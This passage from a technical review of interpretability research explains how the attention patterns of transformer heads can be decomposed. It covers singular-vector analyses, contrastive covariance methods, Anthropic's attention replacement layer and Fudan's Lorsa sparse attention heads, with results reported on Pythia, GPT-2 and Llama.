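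The rule for discarding noise makes the result look somewhat simpler than it is. If the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.8, −1 and −2, they total 5.7, but the rule keeps only 5 and 3, which add up to 8. The excess is always smaller than the smallest term kept, but discarding the negative terms can hide what reduced the head's attention. Franco and Crovella also limited their analysis to cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first.

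A head in GPT-2 Small also has at most 64 singular vectors on each side, all perpendicular, so they can't match every feature if the head responds to more than 64 features or to features that overlap. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) still gives some evidence that they are useful. In its toy model, scores split into a few terms only when a relevant pair of features was present. In Pythia, the scores of heads from a known circuit became sparser over training. Franco and Crovella developed their approach further in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), which looks for low-dimensional signals that one component writes and a later head uses to attend.

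If researchers already have a feature in mind, they can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, pair each query with two keys, one that matches it on the chosen feature and one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. They average the products q kᵀ over many matching pairs and subtract the average over non-matching pairs. The singular vectors of the difference show where queries and keys encode the feature and how many dimensions it takes up.

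Lee and colleagues first tested this method on single attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties if the head had enough dimensions to represent them separately. Swapping two items' coordinates in the recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other. If the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method became unreliable. They also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, where they identified subspaces for semantic categories and for features that bind related items together. Like a linear probe, the method can only find properties that researchers choose to test for.

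*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. It breaks the query and key matrices into components and ranks pairs of them by their effect on the attention pattern. In head 4.11 of GPT-2 Small, which attends to the previous token, some of the strongest pairs match a query component for "follows a name" with a key component for names. This suggests that the head responds to some content as well as to position.

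### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

All these methods explain the attention patterns of the model's own heads. If one behaviour is spread over several heads, each head's pattern may be a confusing mixture. Jermyn and colleagues therefore first tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one, made of many simple heads that compute their own attention patterns. They trained it to reproduce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs.

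They wanted each new head to perform one behaviour, however many dimensions it needed, and found a suitable penalty in theory:

(‖W_QK‖_* × ‖W_OV‖_*)^β, with β between ½ and 1

Here W_OV is the product of a head's output and value matrices, and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. An example shows why β has to lie in this range. Suppose β = 0.75, all non-zero singular values are 1, and the original layer implements two unrelated rules, each of which needs one dimension for attending and one for copying. Two separate heads have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while one head that implements both rules has a penalty of (2 × 2)^0.75, or about 2.8. Separating the rules therefore gives a lower penalty, as it does for any β above ½.

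Induction is different because any match can lead the head to copy any content. With two dimensions for matching and two for copying, one head again has a penalty of about 2.8. Splitting the behaviour into one-dimensional heads would take four heads, one for each combination, with a total penalty of 4. The single head therefore has the lower penalty, as it does for any β below 1.

In practice, some of the new heads did learn specific rules of this kind, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always messy. The team attributes this to problems with training: large numbers of heads were hard to run efficiently, many losses and settings were possible, and no single measure showed which version was better. Jermyn and colleagues still thought the approach could probably work, but they turned to simpler experiments that each addressed one part of the problem.

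### Low-rank sparse attention

Zhengfu He and colleagues at Fudan University got a replacement layer to work by fixing in advance how much each head can copy. Their design, which they call Lorsa, appears in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Each Lorsa head copies a single number and writes along a single direction:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j), contribution to the output = z_i w_o

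At each token, the layer keeps only the K heads with the largest z and sets the rest to zero, much like a TopK SAE. A Lorsa head resembles an attention SAE feature, with w_o as its decoder direction. But the SAE computes the feature's activation from the attention output it is reconstructing, while a Lorsa head computes z from the layer's input, using its own attention pattern.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
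|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

The main compromise, shown in the table, is that each group of 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, shares one attention pattern. Queries and keys with fewer dimensions than in the original heads made the results much worse, and giving thousands of heads full-sized query and key matrices would have required too many computing resources. The team acknowledges that such a group resembles an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on its value dimensions. Heads in the same group often do related things, though some groups have no clear theme.

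An ablation on Pythia shows how much the new patterns add. The FVU was 11.3% with randomly initialised queries and keys, 11.2% when the original model's queries and keys were trained further, and 12.4% when the original ones were kept fixed. He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns something the original patterns lack. But the difference is small, so the original patterns are already nearly sufficient for this kind of reconstruction. The result is weaker support for attention superposition than Anthropic's tests of single-head transcoders, although the two experiments measure different things.

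Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as features of attention SAEs of the same size, measured by how well a language model could predict their activations and the source tokens that contributed to them. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and the SAEs in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. At a 5% significance level, about one significant difference would be expected by chance.

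The heads included known types, such as induction, successor and copy suppression heads. In Llama, the team found a set that handles arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for 62.

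Feature pairs can also explain Lorsa's attention patterns. For the Pythia unit that predicts "you" by induction, He and colleagues measured how removing residual stream SAE features changed its queries and keys. The important query features represent the current token, such as "thank" or "with". The important key features indicate that the token is "you" and that one of those words came before it. This matches the usual account of induction, and the output features of an attention SAE could not have shown it.

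The paper's figure of 25% for Lorsa heads that combine several original heads depends on how many count as "several", and it seems to include only heads that draw on at least three. In the paper's appendix, about half of the Lorsa heads for Pythia-160M get at least 90% of their output from a single original head, a quarter need two to reach 90%, and the remaining quarter need three or more.

Lorsa has several other weaknesses. Most of its heads are inactive, a problem it shares with the team's attention SAEs. In the layer of Pythia where the team compared them, Lorsa had higher error than SAEs with as many parameters, as expected, since it has to predict the attention output instead of reconstructing it. The two methods' errors also tend to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions. Early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads in different layers that work together through queries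 and keys, as the heads in an induction circuit do.

The ICLR 2026 version of the Lorsa paper adds a type of induction head that works on characters instead of whole tokens. Like the 2025 version, it includes an early attempt to replace every layer of a toy transformer with sparse parts, which the Fudan team says revealed clean circuits. The attention units in Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B are Lorsa heads. The tool lists the features that contribute most to each head's attention, both individually and in pairs of a query feature and a key feature (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). These lists explain the attention patterns of the Lorsa heads, which the team trained to match the original layer's output but not its attention patterns. To learn why one of the model's own heads attended to a token, researchers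 still have to analyse that head's queries and keys.
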